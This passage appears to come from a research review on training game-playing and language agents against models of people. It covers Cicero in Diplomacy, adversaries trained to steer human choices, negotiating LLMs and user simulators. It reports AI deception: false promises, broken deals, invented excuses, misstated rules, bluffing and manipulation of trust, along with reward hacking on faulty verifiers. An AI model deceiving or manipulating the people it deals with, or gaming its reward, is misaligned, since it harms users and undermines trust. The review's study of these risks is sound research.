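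A poor anchor can preserve bad behaviour that training would otherwise remove. If betrayal lost the agent 0.02 instead of gaining 0.2, an agent with no penalty would never betray, but one with λ = 0.1 would still do so 8% of the time because the penalty keeps it close to human play, which includes betrayal. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports a similar effect in training with automated checks that accept some wrong answers. In one setting, training without a strong penalty made these wrong answers less common. A stronger penalty kept the model at its original mix of right and wrong answers and cut its accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

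### Changing the goal: the partner's outcome

If the agent's reward includes its partner's score, betrayal may stop being worthwhile. Suppose betrayal raises the agent's score by 0.2 and lowers the victim's by 0.3, and the agent gives the victim's score a weight of w. Betrayal then changes the agent's reward by 0.2 − 0.3w, which is negative if w is more than two-thirds. At w = 0.7, even an agent with λ = 0.0001 would practically never betray. Changing the agent's goal can therefore remove the incentive to betray, which a KL penalty can only counteract.

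Adding the other players' scores to an agent's reward, each multiplied by a weight w, works less well when one player's gain is another's loss. Under sum-of-squares scoring, the scores in a Diplomacy game always add up to 1. If betrayal only moves 0.2 from the victim to the agent, it adds 0.2(1 − w) to the agent's reward, which is positive for any weight below 1. At a weight of 1, every result would give the agent the same reward, so it would have no reason to prefer one over another.

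Outside games, the partner's outcome is also hard to measure. Cohen and colleagues' teacher was trying to improve the student's mood, and it learned to say nothing. A reward based on satisfaction can also encourage deception, because a person who never discovers the deception may be satisfied.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove a related limit for models that learn from an automated checker. If the checker accepts some wrong answers, the training record looks exactly as it would if those answers were right. No method that relies on this record alone, including a KL penalty, can guarantee fewer wrong answers without risking the loss of right ones. In their experiments, they reduced the errors by auditing some of the accepted answers and using the results to correct the training.

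A designer could similarly audit some of a negotiating agent's successful deals and penalize the agent for any false statements or feigned interest found. This would also change the goal, and it would directly target deception, including the kinds people often use.

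## Evidence that human-compatible agents deceive and steer people

A deceptive tactic that works on most people, and that people often use themselves, can survive all three training methods. The most closely studied agent that could have learned such tactics is Cicero, which Meta built to play Diplomacy with people while negotiating in English. Cicero is closely related to Diplodocus, but it can also make and break promises. Meta took separate steps to keep it honest, and other researchers have since checked how well they worked.

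### How Cicero chooses its moves

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown et al., 2022) describes Cicero, an agent that combines a planner, which chooses moves, with a language model, which writes messages to fit them. The planner uses DiL-piKL to predict what the other players will do. Its anchor policy τ is a clone that takes the conversation as well as the board as input, so a message from another player changes the prediction. If England promises to retreat, the clone raises the predicted probability of a retreat, while the reward term lowers it if England would do better by attacking. Cicero does this without trying to classify messages as true or false.

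In one published position, Cicero is playing France and has offered England a truce. If England accepts, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that England will retreat, and withdraws its own fleet. If England replies that it can't trust France, Cicero predicts about a 90% chance that England will attack, so it attacks Edinburgh with its fleet and keeps its armies on the coast to defend. If England asks France to vacate Kiel and Holland in return, Cicero withdraws the fleet but keeps its armies in place, because moving them would leave it too vulnerable.

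Cicero then chooses its own action a to maximize

u(a) + λ ln τ(a),

where u(a) is its expected reward given the predicted moves and λ is 0.003. Because the clone has read the conversation, a promise makes it more costly for Cicero to do something else. Suppose that after a promise the clone gives keeping it a probability of 0.90 and a particular betrayal 0.02. The betrayal then carries an extra penalty of 0.003 × ln(0.90/0.02), or about 0.011. If an outright win is worth 1, Cicero keeps this promise when betrayal would gain it less than 0.011 and breaks it when betrayal would gain more.

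### How Cicero writes its messages

Before writing a message, Cicero gives its language model an "intent", which lists Cicero's own moves and the moves it aims to get the recipient to make. Cicero's listed moves for the current turn are the ones it actually plans at that moment. For the recipient, the planner picks the moves that are best for Cicero among those the person is fairly likely to make.

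To train Cicero's language model to follow intents, the developers had to label 12.9 million messages from human games with the moves that each message implied. Players' later moves were unreliable labels because people lie and change their minds, so the developers trained a separate model on situations in which a lie detector found no deception, and used its predictions as labels. In a small test, 97% of the labels matched the content of the message. Experts judged 93% of Cicero's own messages in 126 positions to be consistent with its plans, even before filtering.

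This method mainly ties a message to Cicero's moves on the current turn. For later turns, the intents contain a clone's prediction of what a person would do, so a promise about next year may not match what Cicero later plans. Intents also don't cover what a message says about the writer's life or feelings. The developers used the honest examples only to train the labelling model, so on those subjects the language model imitates the people in its training data, including those who lied.

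Several filters then check each message. A group of 16 classifiers looks for nonsense and caught 83% of it in a test. Another filter rejects messages that make Cicero's planned moves seem less likely, and it caught 65% of the messages that contradicted the plan. A truthful message may warn a player whom Cicero is about to attack, so a third filter estimates how each possible message would change the other players' moves and drops any message that would lower Cicero's expected score.

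The third filter selects messages by their effect on the reader, though it doesn't invent lies. If Cicero is about to attack someone, the filter is likely to reject a candid message and pass a vague or friendly one. This is intentional influence in Carroll and Chan's sense, since the program compares the consequences of different messages before it sends one. The filter mostly encourages withholding information, which people in Diplomacy also do all the time.

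### Forty games and a claim of honesty

Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022, with five minutes of negotiation per turn. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five.

The website had told its users that it took part in AI research, but nobody told the players that they were facing a program in these games. No in-game message suggested that any player had noticed, although one voiced a suspicion afterwards. The players' most basic false belief, that Cicero was a person, therefore came partly from the test's design.

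Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that they reached human-level performance with Cicero, an agent that was "largely honest and helpful" to the people it spoke with. Mike Lewis, one of the developers, said that Cicero was designed never to backstab intentionally but that "sometimes it changes its mind", according to Rock Paper Shotgun's *Meta's new AI can beat human players at Diplomacy*. An early article in The Conversation, *An AI named Cicero can beat humans in Diplomacy*, went further. It said that Cicero never goes back on its deals and suggested that people could beat it by exploiting this.

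### A false promise, a dropped promise and a false excuse

In *AI Deception* (2023), Park, Goldstein and colleagues read transcripts of Cicero's games and came to a very different view. They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others to achieve something other than the truth. This definition doesn't require an AI system to have beliefs or goals of its own.

Their most serious case is a promise that Cicero apparently never meant to keep. Playing as France, it agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to help defend England if anyone moved there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. A change of mind can't explain the false promise, because the agreement with Germany came first.

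It is less clear that Cicero planned the deception as a human player would. Its planner considered only the current turn, and the developers state that it did not model how messages might affect relationships over a whole game. The language model received both conversations as input, and it may have reassured England because people in that position usually do. If so, England was still deceived, but the lie came from imitating human negotiators rather than from a long-term scheme.

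In the same game, Cicero agreed with England to keep a zone between them free of troops, but soon proposed to Germany that they attack England. This fits Lewis's description of an agent that changes its mind. Cicero makes a new plan every time it sends or receives a message, and only the small penalty discourages it from going back on what it said earlier. An honest person who has to break a promise can warn the other side, but Cicero's third filter tends to remove that kind of warning.

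Cicero also attacked Russia in another game after agreeing not to. When the person playing Russia asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to betray it after making gains in Turkey. This may not have been the real reason, since the language model wrote the explanation and the planner chose the attack.

The false excuse is a different kind of failure. After Cicero's servers went down for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been, and it answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Cicero's intents don't cover statements like this, and the excuse didn't help the planner secure any move. The language model produced it because people write such things in online games. The excuse may have helped Cicero pass as human, but a single remark isn't good evidence of the systematic strategy that Park and colleagues' definition requires.

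Park and colleagues treat the three cases as proof that Cicero learned to deceive despite its training on truthful data. The cases show that it was not always honest, but they don't show how often it deceived people, because Park and colleagues chose them for being deceptive. Cicero won the game that included the North Sea promise by a wide margin, but that doesn't show how much the promise contributed.

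Cicero wrote in ordinary English to people who thought they were talking to a person. This makes it a better test of deception than a computer opponent in a strategy game that sometimes attacks despite a peace treaty, although Diplomacy players do accept that others may lie to them. Some readers doubt that any of this matters outside the game. In a LessWrong discussion, *On the Diplomacy AI*, one commenter compared Cicero to such an opponent and thought it made little sense to call Cicero's behavior deception.

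### How often Cicero breaks its word

To get rates rather than examples, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues ran 24 new games (*More Victories, Less Cooperation*, 2024). Each had two to four human players, with copies of Cicero in the other seats. This time, the people knew that some players were programs, but not which ones. They marked every message they sent as true, false or neutral, and every message they received as a truth or a lie. Before each round of negotiation, they also entered the moves they planned to make.

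The researchers trained a parser to turn messages into moves. They counted a broken commitment when a player agreed to a move and then didn't make it, and a successful persuasion when a player made a suggested move that wasn't in their original plan.

| Sender and recipient | Messages with a broken commitment | Suggestions that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Person to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
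| Cicero to person | 0.76% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.57% | 7.0% |

By this measure, Cicero broke commitments to people about half as often as people broke commitments to each other, and it was about half as persuasive. The comparison of broken commitments is rough, because only 51% of the cases the parser flagged were real and it missed 29% of the real ones. The parser also counts honest changes of plan, and it can't detect a false offer of alliance that names no moves, a common kind of lie in Diplomacy. It might well have missed the North Sea promise. The persuasion measure was more accurate, with 81% of flagged cases correct, although a player might have changed plans for other reasons.

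The human players nevertheless marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. These suspicions are a poor guide to the truth, because people correctly identified only five of the 45 lies they told one another. About 5% of their own messages to Cicero were deliberate lies, compared with about 2% of their messages to people.

Players were fairly good at telling which opponents were programs. Wongkamjan and colleagues scored their guesses with a measure that combines how many programs a player identified with how often the player's guesses were right, where 1 is perfect. The average rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 by the end of the game, and even newcomers reached 0.77. Cicero's passing as human in 2022 evidently depended on people not looking for a program.

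Knowing about Cicero may also have made people harder to persuade, so the 10.9% success rate could understate its influence in the original league, where nobody knew about it. There is no comparable figure for the league because no one recorded players' initial plans in those games.

### Whether talk or tactics won the games

Copies of Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but they held 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 games if every seat had an equal chance. A fairer comparison is between people and copies of Cicero that played the same country. Cicero finished with more supply centres on average in all seven countries, but the difference ranged from 7.9 against 1.0 as Austria to 4.1 against 3.9 as Italy.

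If an agent beats people while breaking fewer promises and persuading less often than they do, it probably owes most of its success to its moves. Wongkamjan and colleagues tested this more directly with 180 games among copies of Cicero. In each game, three of the seven copies sent messages and four were silent. Depending on the game, the three sent ordinary messages, only messages about moves, or random messages from old games.

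The content of Cicero's messages made no measurable difference when the recipients were other copies of Cicero. The better of the two meaningful kinds of message gained a player 0.2 more supply centres than random messages did (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 0.9). By comparison, playing as France instead of Russia gained 2.8.

People may respond to messages differently, but their results with Diplodocus suggest the same thing. Diplodocus averaged 26% to 27% in games with people where nobody could send messages, almost the same as Cicero's score in games where everyone could. The players and conditions differed, so this doesn't prove that talk was worthless. An agent that stayed silent while everyone else negotiated might find the other six allied against it. Cicero may have needed to talk well enough to avoid this, and relied on tactics for the rest. A silent or restricted Cicero still needs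 to be tested in games with people who can talk, and Wongkamjan and colleagues planned a version that could send only messages about moves.

The same group later found a way to estimate what a particular deception is worth. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, used Cicero's own estimates of expected reward to examine proposals. For example, suppose Austria asks Italy for support and promises help in return. They calculate three quantities:

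- The bait is how much Italy would gain by agreeing if Austria kept its promise.
- The switch is how much worse off Italy would be if it agreed and Austria betrayed it, compared with Austria keeping its word.
- The edge is how much Austria, if it plans a betrayal, gains from Italy's agreement.

A classifier that used these quantities and the text of the message flagged 20 of 1,000 messages from human games. Nineteen of the 20 were lies, but the classifier missed another 61 lies. A language model given the same task flagged almost half of all messages, and over 90% of those it flagged were true. The researchers want to use the classifier to warn people about suspicious offers. The edge would also be useful for studying agents because it separates false promises that gain something from those that are mistakes, which counting broken commitments can't do.

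### Training an adversary on a model of people

Cicero's developers wanted it to cooperate, but Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, set out to train programs that would influence people. They first recorded people's choices in a simple task and trained a small neural network to predict them. They then froze this network and used reinforcement learning to train an adversary that controlled what the network experienced, and tested the adversary on new people. BRBot's training followed the same steps, with a clone of Diplomacy players in place of the network.

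In one task, people repeatedly choose between two squares and see a smiling face if their choice earns a reward. The adversary tries to make them prefer one of the squares, its target. It must assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it can't reward the target more often.

The adversary got around this rule by controlling when people saw the rewards. It began by rewarding the target. Once a person had settled on it, the adversary assigned rewards to the other square, where the person was unlikely to find them. It also learned to exploit people who alternated. If someone tried the other square, got nothing and seemed about to return to the target, the adversary placed a reward on the other square.

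In another task, people press a key when they see one shape and hold back when they see a rarer one. The adversary could change the order of the shapes but not their number. It put more of the rare shapes near the end, when people's attention was more likely to lapse.

The last task is a ten-round trust game. In each round, a person receives 20 units and may invest some of them with the adversary. The experimenter triples the investment, and the adversary decides how much to pay back. The researchers trained one adversary to earn as much as possible and another to make the two players' total earnings equal.

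| Task | People used to train the model | New people tested | Result with the new people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two squares | 484 | 157 | They chose the target 70% of the time, against 50% for an even split |
| Holding back | 770 | 139 | They made 11.7 errors on average, against 9.5 with a random order |
| Trust, maximum earnings | 232 | 209 | The adversary earned significantly more than one that repaid at random |
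| Trust, equal earnings | 232 | 155 | The gap in earnings was significantly smaller than with random repayment |

The adversary that maximized its earnings repaid generously in the early rounds, even when the person had invested little. It then cut its repayments sharply and gave nothing back in the last round. It never made a false statement, but it led people to expect fair treatment and then profited by treating them unfairly. This meets the definition of manipulation more clearly than most of Cicero's broken promises do, because the early generosity increased the adversary's earnings only through its effect on people's trust.

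These exploits, developed on simulated people, also worked on real ones. In the task with two squares, the adversary got its human model to choose the target 76.4% of the time, about six percentage points more often than real people. By contrast, the trained negotiators in *Deal or No Deal?* lost their whole advantage against real people. The adversary's tasks are far simpler than a negotiation, so a small network can predict people's choices in them quite well.

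The quality of the human model also mattered. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary on a standard learning algorithm instead of human choices. It got that algorithm to choose the target about 73% of the time, but got the human model to do so only 58.1% of the time. A more accurate model of people removes exploits that depend on simulator flaws, but also gives an agent better practice at exploiting human weaknesses.

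People differ in how easily an adversary can steer them. *Attractor Inversion* (George, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) analysed the same two kinds of task, choosing between options and holding back, using even smaller networks, which are easier to inspect. Under ordinary rewards, people turned slightly against an option when it went unrewarded, but under the adversary's rewards they came to prefer it despite the lack of reward. About 36% of people resisted, and most of these had been nearly indifferent between the options beforehand. People's earlier behaviour predicted their susceptibility fairly well, with a correlation of −0.60.

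George and colleagues suggest using this to detect services that manipulate their users and to protect those most at risk. An adaptive agent could use the same information to find the people most worth manipulating.

The direct effects in these experiments were modest. The adversary caused only about two extra errors over the 350 trials of the key-pressing task, and the choice between two squares mattered little to anyone. The adversary also controlled the rewards or the order of events, which a partner in conversation usually can't. The approach also extends to groups. In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) found that an AI assistant trained on a model of people's trust could mislead teams playing a quiz and lower their scores.

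### Steering people towards better results

The same training can also produce a fair outcome, as it did with the adversary that equalized earnings in the trust game. Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give a fuller example in Overcooked. They trained an agent only on recordings of people playing with each other, aiming to have it improve the choices of a partner who was playing badly.

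Their method learns the value Q(a) of each action from the recordings. It could easily overestimate actions that people never tried, so it adds the penalty

α [ln Σ exp Q(a) − Q(h)],

where h is the action the person took, the sum covers all available actions, and α sets the penalty's weight. The part in brackets is minus the logarithm of the probability that a policy proportional to exp(Q) would give to the person's action. This is the same penalty that behavioural cloning uses. Averaged over the recordings, it equals the KL divergence from the human policy to that policy, plus a constant. Hong and colleagues don't describe their agent as human-regularized, but the penalty has much the same effect.

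The agent still learned to influence people in ways that the recordings didn't contain. In one kitchen, the team earned double if the person delivered the soup. The agent learned to put a plate on a counter near the person and go to fetch more ingredients. In one game, the person dropped an onion, picked up the plate and served the soup. Nobody in the recordings had passed a plate to get a partner to use it. The algorithm combined two behaviors that were in the recordings. Some people had put down a plate they picked up by mistake, and others had picked up a plate that happened to be nearby.

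In a second experiment, soups made only from tomatoes were worth double. A version of the agent that estimated its human partner's current strategy learned to block the person's way to the onions. Once the person turned to the tomatoes, the agent moved aside and returned to its own work.

Ten people tested the agents, playing 30 games for each method and kitchen. Teams with the new agents scored higher than teams with agents trained by imitation, and in the first experiment they also beat teams with a fictitious co-play agent. To check where the gain came from, Hong and colleagues paired the agents from the second experiment with a program that always took onions and couldn't be influenced. The agents then scored about the same, which suggests that the new agent did better with people because it changed what they did.

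Neither tactic fits the definition of manipulation well. The person could see the plate or the blocked path, the agent made no false claim, and both players shared the extra reward. But the agent didn't explain what it was doing or ask whether the person agreed with the goal. Hong and colleagues warn that this kind of influence becomes harmful when an agent has the wrong objective, citing recommender systems that waste people's time.

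The experiment also shows a limit of keeping an agent close to human data. A penalty on individual actions still lets the agent combine familiar actions into an unfamiliar strategy. Putting down a plate looks human whatever the agent's purpose. In a negotiation, an agent could likewise deceive people in a new way with ordinary questions, compliments and offers.

### Separating human regularization from other causes

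Cicero shows that a human-regularized agent can deceive people, but it doesn't show that regularization caused the deception. Its false statements could have come from a language model that imitated liars, a planner that broke promises when it gained by doing so, or a filter that removed warnings. The penalty for departing from its anchor policy may have made Cicero more honest, because that policy takes promises into account. In the earlier example, Cicero would break its promise for a gain of more than 0.011. With no penalty, it would do so for any gain, and with λ = 0.1, the gain would have to exceed 0.38.

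The two training experiments don't settle the matter either. Dezfouli and colleagues didn't penalize their adversaries for behaving unlike people, so their results show the danger of practising against an accurate human model, not the effect of such a penalty. Hong and colleagues used a penalty but didn't test their agent without it.

A proper test would compare agents that differ only in regularization. Researchers could keep Cicero's language model and filters fixed, vary the λ it uses for its own moves, and have each version play with people who don't know which one they are facing. They could then count the promises each version broke and estimate the gain from each broken promise, for example with the edge. An agent that invented its own language wouldn't work here because people couldn't understand its promises. A second comparison could keep λ fixed and replace the language model with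 one trained only on honest messages, to find out how many of the lies come from imitation.

None of the studies discussed here made such a comparison. Bakhtin and colleagues do compare human-regularized agents with agents trained by unregularized self-play, but only on how well they play with people. Some of the necessary data may already exist, because Diplodocus, BRBot and DORA each played 50 games with people in the same tournament. The agents couldn't make promises, but researchers could count how often each one attacked a player who had supported it on the previous turn, and measure how much it gained by doing so.

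## Language models trained against simulated users and negotiators

Developers train language models in much the same way as the game-playing agents above. They use reinforcement learning to increase a reward, may add a KL penalty to keep the model near a reference model, and often have another model play the person it talks to. But the reference is rarely a model of human behavior, and the simulated person is often an ordinary assistant told to act like a user.

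### What the KL penalty anchors to

Developers usually build an assistant by training a model to predict a huge amount of text, then fine-tuning it on examples of good replies. Reinforcement learning starts from the fine-tuned model, often with the same objective as piKL but a different anchor policy. The anchor, called the reference model, is normally the fine-tuned model, and researchers usually write the regularization strength as β instead of λ. The reference model was trained on English written by people, so the penalty discourages private codes. But it was also trained to reply as an assistant, so it is a poor guide to which bargaining tactics people use and how often. If it already tends to flatter users, the penalty does little to discourage flattery.

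Training may never involve imitating people's behaviour at all. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents*, trained agents to pursue private goals in role-played conversations. The agents first imitated responses from a stronger language model, and reinforcement learning then penalized their distance from a reference model. For each token (a word or part of a word) that the agent produced, the penalty before multiplying by β was

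ρ − ln ρ − 1,

where ρ is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the agent's. If the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.1 and the agent gives it 0.5, ρ is 0.2 and the penalty is 0.81. Over many tokens drawn from the agent's policy, ρ averages 1, which leaves the average of −ln ρ, the KL divergence. The agents' test partners were language models too.

An ordinary language model can be poor at predicting what people write. In *ODYSSIM*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained models to imitate human behaviour on 21.4 million interactions from 62 public datasets. After the first stage of training, their model with 8 billion parameters had a perplexity of 4.95 on held-out human messages, compared with 12.54 for Qwen3-8B, a general model of the same size. The logarithm of perplexity is the average loss per token, so the trained model's loss was lower by ln(12.54/4.95),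 or about 0.93 nats per token. Some of this difference probably comes from learning the format of these particular datasets. Still, the difference adds up to about 46 nats over a 50-token message, while Cohen and colleagues' simulated teacher needed a budget of only 20 to fall silent for a whole conversation.

The penalty is also weak in practice. OpenAI set β to 0.02 for InstructGPT (2022), a forerunner of ChatGPT. At that strength, if two replies are equally likely under the starting model but one earns 0.2 more reward, the best policy chooses it about 22,000 times as often as the other. DeepSeek used 0.04 for DeepSeekMath (2024) and 0.001 for DeepSeek-R1 (2025), though these values aren't directly comparable because the rewards differ in scale. DAPO (2025), an influential recipe for training reasoning models, drops the penalty because its developers expected a model to move far from its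 starting point as it learned to reason at length.

Two recent papers on social agents, *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) and *Breaking the Impasse* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), also present training objectives without a KL term. MIMESIS uses clipping, which limits how much the model can gain from changing a token's probability in any one update, but many small updates can still take the model far from where it started.

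### Language models that negotiate

In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2024), Liao, Tomlin and Klein returned to the *Deal or No Deal?* task of dividing books, hats and balls. They had a language model negotiate with a copy of itself, fine-tuned it on the more successful conversations, and repeated the process several times. They tried a cooperative version of the game, a competitive one and one in between. The trained models scored 14 to 17 times as high as the original model in self-play, and 2.5 to 6 times as high when playing with people.

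A score can rise that much only if it starts near zero, so the models probably gained a lot just by learning to complete a valid deal. The result also shows that models that start out fluent in English don't necessarily develop a private language through self-play. As in the earlier experiment by Lewis and colleagues, the gain was much smaller with people than in simulation.

More recent negotiators have mostly met only other models. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer on the prices it obtained. Each buyer had a secret budget B and each seller a secret cost C. A deal at price P earned the buyer

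(B − P) / |B − C|.

A buyer with a budget of $56, facing a seller with a cost of $26, would earn 26/30, or about 0.87, for a deal at $30. Failing to agree earned zero. The seller was a language model, and the researchers' program blocked any offer below the seller's cost, so the buyer couldn't profit if the model failed to keep to its limit. The seller could still concede too easily at prices above its cost.

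The buyer first learned to open with very low offers, which led to deadlock. It then learned to make concessions, and later returned to lower openings while still reaching a deal about 90% of the time. On new products, it averaged a reward of 0.77, compared with 0.40 for GPT-5.4. When GPT-5.4 played the seller, the trained buyer averaged 0.41 and GPT-5.4 as buyer averaged 0.18. The 0.77 figure needs some caution because the paper gives it both as the average reward and as the average share of the savings in completed deals, which can't both be right if a quarter of the negotiations failed and scored zero.

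In one published negotiation, a buyer with a budget of $56 wrote, "$30? I can go no higher. That's my best offer." The seller accepted. By Carson's account, this may be an ordinary bluff rather than a lie, but the statement was still false and the reward encouraged it. No person took part, so we don't know how well the tactic would work on people.

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) found clearer deception. In their game, two players divide ten coins each round. Each holds a secret rock, paper or scissors card, and the coins are worth ten times as much to the player with the winning card. The players each send one message, then claim coins simultaneously. If they tell the truth and give all the coins to the player who values them more, they average 50 points each. Ordinary reinforcement learning in self-play produced agents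 that revealed their cards honestly but both claimed all the coins, averaging 27.5 points each.

The researchers then trained an agent against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, set to do little reasoning. The agent learned to misstate the rules. For example, it claimed that scissors beat rock, so it should get more coins, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. Few people would, so the tactic seems to exploit a flaw in the simulator more than a human weakness, but the agent still learned to deceive simply because deception earned points.

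Their remedy, Advantage Alignment, changes what the agent learns from each action. Let A₁ be how much better than expected an action turned out for the agent, and A₂ how much better for its partner. Ordinary training reinforces an action in proportion to A₁. Advantage Alignment uses

A₁ + c · S · A₂,

where c is a fixed weight and S is a total of the agent's own earlier values of A₁, with recent ones counting for more. Suppose an action costs the agent 0.5 and helps its partner by 1, and c is 0.5. If the agent has been doing well, with S = 2, the total is +0.5 and training encourages the action. If S = −2, the total is −1.5 and training discourages it. The agent therefore learns to return favours and to stop cooperating with a partner that takes advantage of it.

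Two Advantage Alignment agents averaged 41.6 points each when playing each other. Against greedy agents, they scored 26.2 to their opponents' 30.0, while agents trained only to maximize the joint score lost 17.5 to 50.6. A new agent trained against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate with it instead of exploiting it. But the method does not make an agent fair to everyone. It outscored partners that always cooperated by 44.9 to 37.1, so a trusting person might also get the worse deal. Two of the eight training runs still produced greedy agents.

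Piche and colleagues also had agents practise against saved copies of their earlier selves, a simple kind of partner population. Without the change to the objective, these agents became greedy in all three games. Past versions of a selfish agent provided variety but no reason to stop being selfish. All the test partners were programs.

*Breaking the Impasse* trains a single model to play both sides of a game, so the opponent changes as the model learns. Wang and colleagues found that such games soon all end the same way, which leaves the model with nothing to learn from because every result is the expected one. Their method detects this by comparing a fast and a slow running average of the reward, then gives more weight to rare outcomes. In a trading game, a small model trained this way won 32% of its games against three commercial models, compared with 21% for the best earlier method. The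 extra weight goes to any unusual win, whether it came from a good offer or a deception. People didn't play in these tests either.

Hidden-role games reward deception more openly. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) found in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* that rewarding agents only for winning gave unstable results, while rewarding specific skills worked better. In the game Avalon, one model's accuracy at inferring players' secret teams rose from about 55% to 78%. Other agents learned to steer votes. An agent would need both skills to choose whom to manipulate and how. Human observers rated the agents' persuasiveness, but all the players were language models.

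Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, counted eight tactics in messages from people and models, including reasoning, compliments, apologies and reassurance. Models differed substantially from people, especially in how they reassured others and shared personal thoughts. Fine-tuning on 18,420 human messages narrowed the gap, but making negotiators sound more like people would not make them honest.

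The researchers chose those messages from turns after which the sender gained supply centres. This favours messages that worked, whether or not they were true. None of the eight categories separates a sincere reassurance from a false one, so a model could match people perfectly on this measure and deceive as often as they do. Li and colleagues compared written replies and did not have the models play against people.

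### Assistants that practise with simulated users

User simulators let developers train an assistant on whole conversations without recruiting people for each one. The usual simulator is another assistant told to play a user, but it tends to be too cooperative and too clear. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, May 2026) tested whether more humanlike simulators produce assistants that people prefer.

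The researchers trained copies of the same small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and changed only the simulator. The first simulator role-played a user throughout. The second started with a real user's opening message, and the third added instructions about the user's personality. The fourth was a human model, fine-tuned on what users had written in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Each simulator was given its user's goal, but the assistant had to find it out. Two other language models scored each whole conversation from 0 to 10.

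The table shows the assistants' scores, rescaled to 100, with the first role-player and with a second human model that none of them had trained with. The next column gives the share of requirements they met on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users. The last column shows how often people preferred each assistant to the original model.

| Training partner | Score with first role-player | Score with new human model | WildBench requirements met | Preferred by people |
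|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 68.5 | 61.1 | 51.1% | – |
| Role-player | 88.5 | 73.0 | 53.6% | 50.6% |
| With real opening message | 87.6 | 74.7 | 56.6% | Not tested |
| With personality | 87.6 | 76.8 | 57.7% | Not tested |
| Human model | 88.7 | 82.8 | 61.5% | 58.1% |

In the human test, 283 people wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with help from two unnamed assistants. On each of at least five turns, they saw both replies side by side and chose the better one. The assistant trained with the human model beat the original in 58.1% of choices (95% confidence interval 54.3% to 61.8%) and beat the one trained with the role-player in 57.3% (53.4% to 61.1%). People had no clear preference between the assistant trained with the role-player and the original.

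This is some of the best evidence that a realistic partner matters in language-model training, because the researchers kept everything else the same and tested the result with people. However, the advantage is modest, and people compared the assistant trained with the human model only with the one trained with the simplest role-player. On WildBench, the assistant trained with the human model also beat the one trained with the most elaborate role-player, but by a smaller margin, 58.5% to 41.5%. The researchers trained only one assistant for each simulator, so the confidence intervals don't include differences between training runs.

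Larger user simulators helped only if they had learned from people. Increasing the size of such a simulator from 7 billion to 32 billion parameters raised the share of WildBench requirements met from 60.7% to 64.8%. Using larger, more capable assistants to role-play users brought no significant improvement. A more capable assistant writes more fluent messages, but that doesn't make it better at imitating a user.

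Tests with new simulators ranked the two assistants in the same order as tests with people, but greatly exaggerated the benefit of training with the role-player. The assistant trained that way scored 12 points higher than the original when tested with the new human model, yet people liked it about as much as the original.

### How realistic simulated users are

The same limit applies to MIMESIS, a user simulator that Meta researchers presented in October 2026. Phan and colleagues first trained it on human conversations. They added a dataset in which people explained why they sent each message and how they felt about the reply, so that the simulator learned to produce a private thought before writing. They then used reinforcement learning to teach it 13 habits of real users, such as changing their requirements partway through or failing to answer a clarifying question.

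Such habits affect how hard an agent's job is. On τ-bench, a test of customer service tasks, an agent built on GPT-5.5 succeeded with real users 63.6% of the time. When leading commercial models played the users, its success rate rose to 82–84%. With simulators trained to play users, its success rate was within about 10 percentage points of its rate with real users.

The researchers then froze MIMESIS and trained agents with it. Across eight kinds of task, these agents averaged 29.5 points with nine simulators they had not encountered in training, compared with 26.1 for agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user, and they scored higher with all nine. The average rose to 31.1 when a coach read the simulated user's private thoughts and wrote notes on how the agent could have served the user better. This gain came from telling the agent what its partner was thinking, which would be just as useful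 to an agent whose reward came at the user's expense.

None of these test partners was a person. Suh and colleagues' results make it plausible that agents trained with MIMESIS would also do better with people, but a gain of three to five points with other simulators can't establish it.

Some simulators now come close to real users on particular measures. The final *ODYSSIM* model scored 93.2 on a test of how users react to an agent, and real users scored 93.5. In Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, a language model compared each simulated reply with the real user's and rated from 1 to 7 how likely the simulated one was to be human. The simulator's reward was

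(min(score, 5) − 1) / 6.

The cap at 5 was there because early versions had learned to look more human to the judge than people did.

Wang and colleagues then asked 360 people to pick out the real user's reply. They chose the simulated reply 57% of the time in chatbot conversations and 50% in Reddit discussions. Because people picked the simulated chatbot replies more often than the real ones, the simulator may be exaggerating what readers expect of real users. Participants also judged only single replies, so the test can't show whether the simulator would believe the same false claims as a person or lose patience at the same point.

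Checks on simulators can also miss serious faults. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (November 2026), deliberately gave simulated users ten kinds of fault, such as forgetting requirements, giving up early or approving broken work. Three existing sets of tests detected five or six of the ten, and a fourth detected none. None detected when a simulated user favoured one agent over others, and some overall scores were higher for users that approved broken work.

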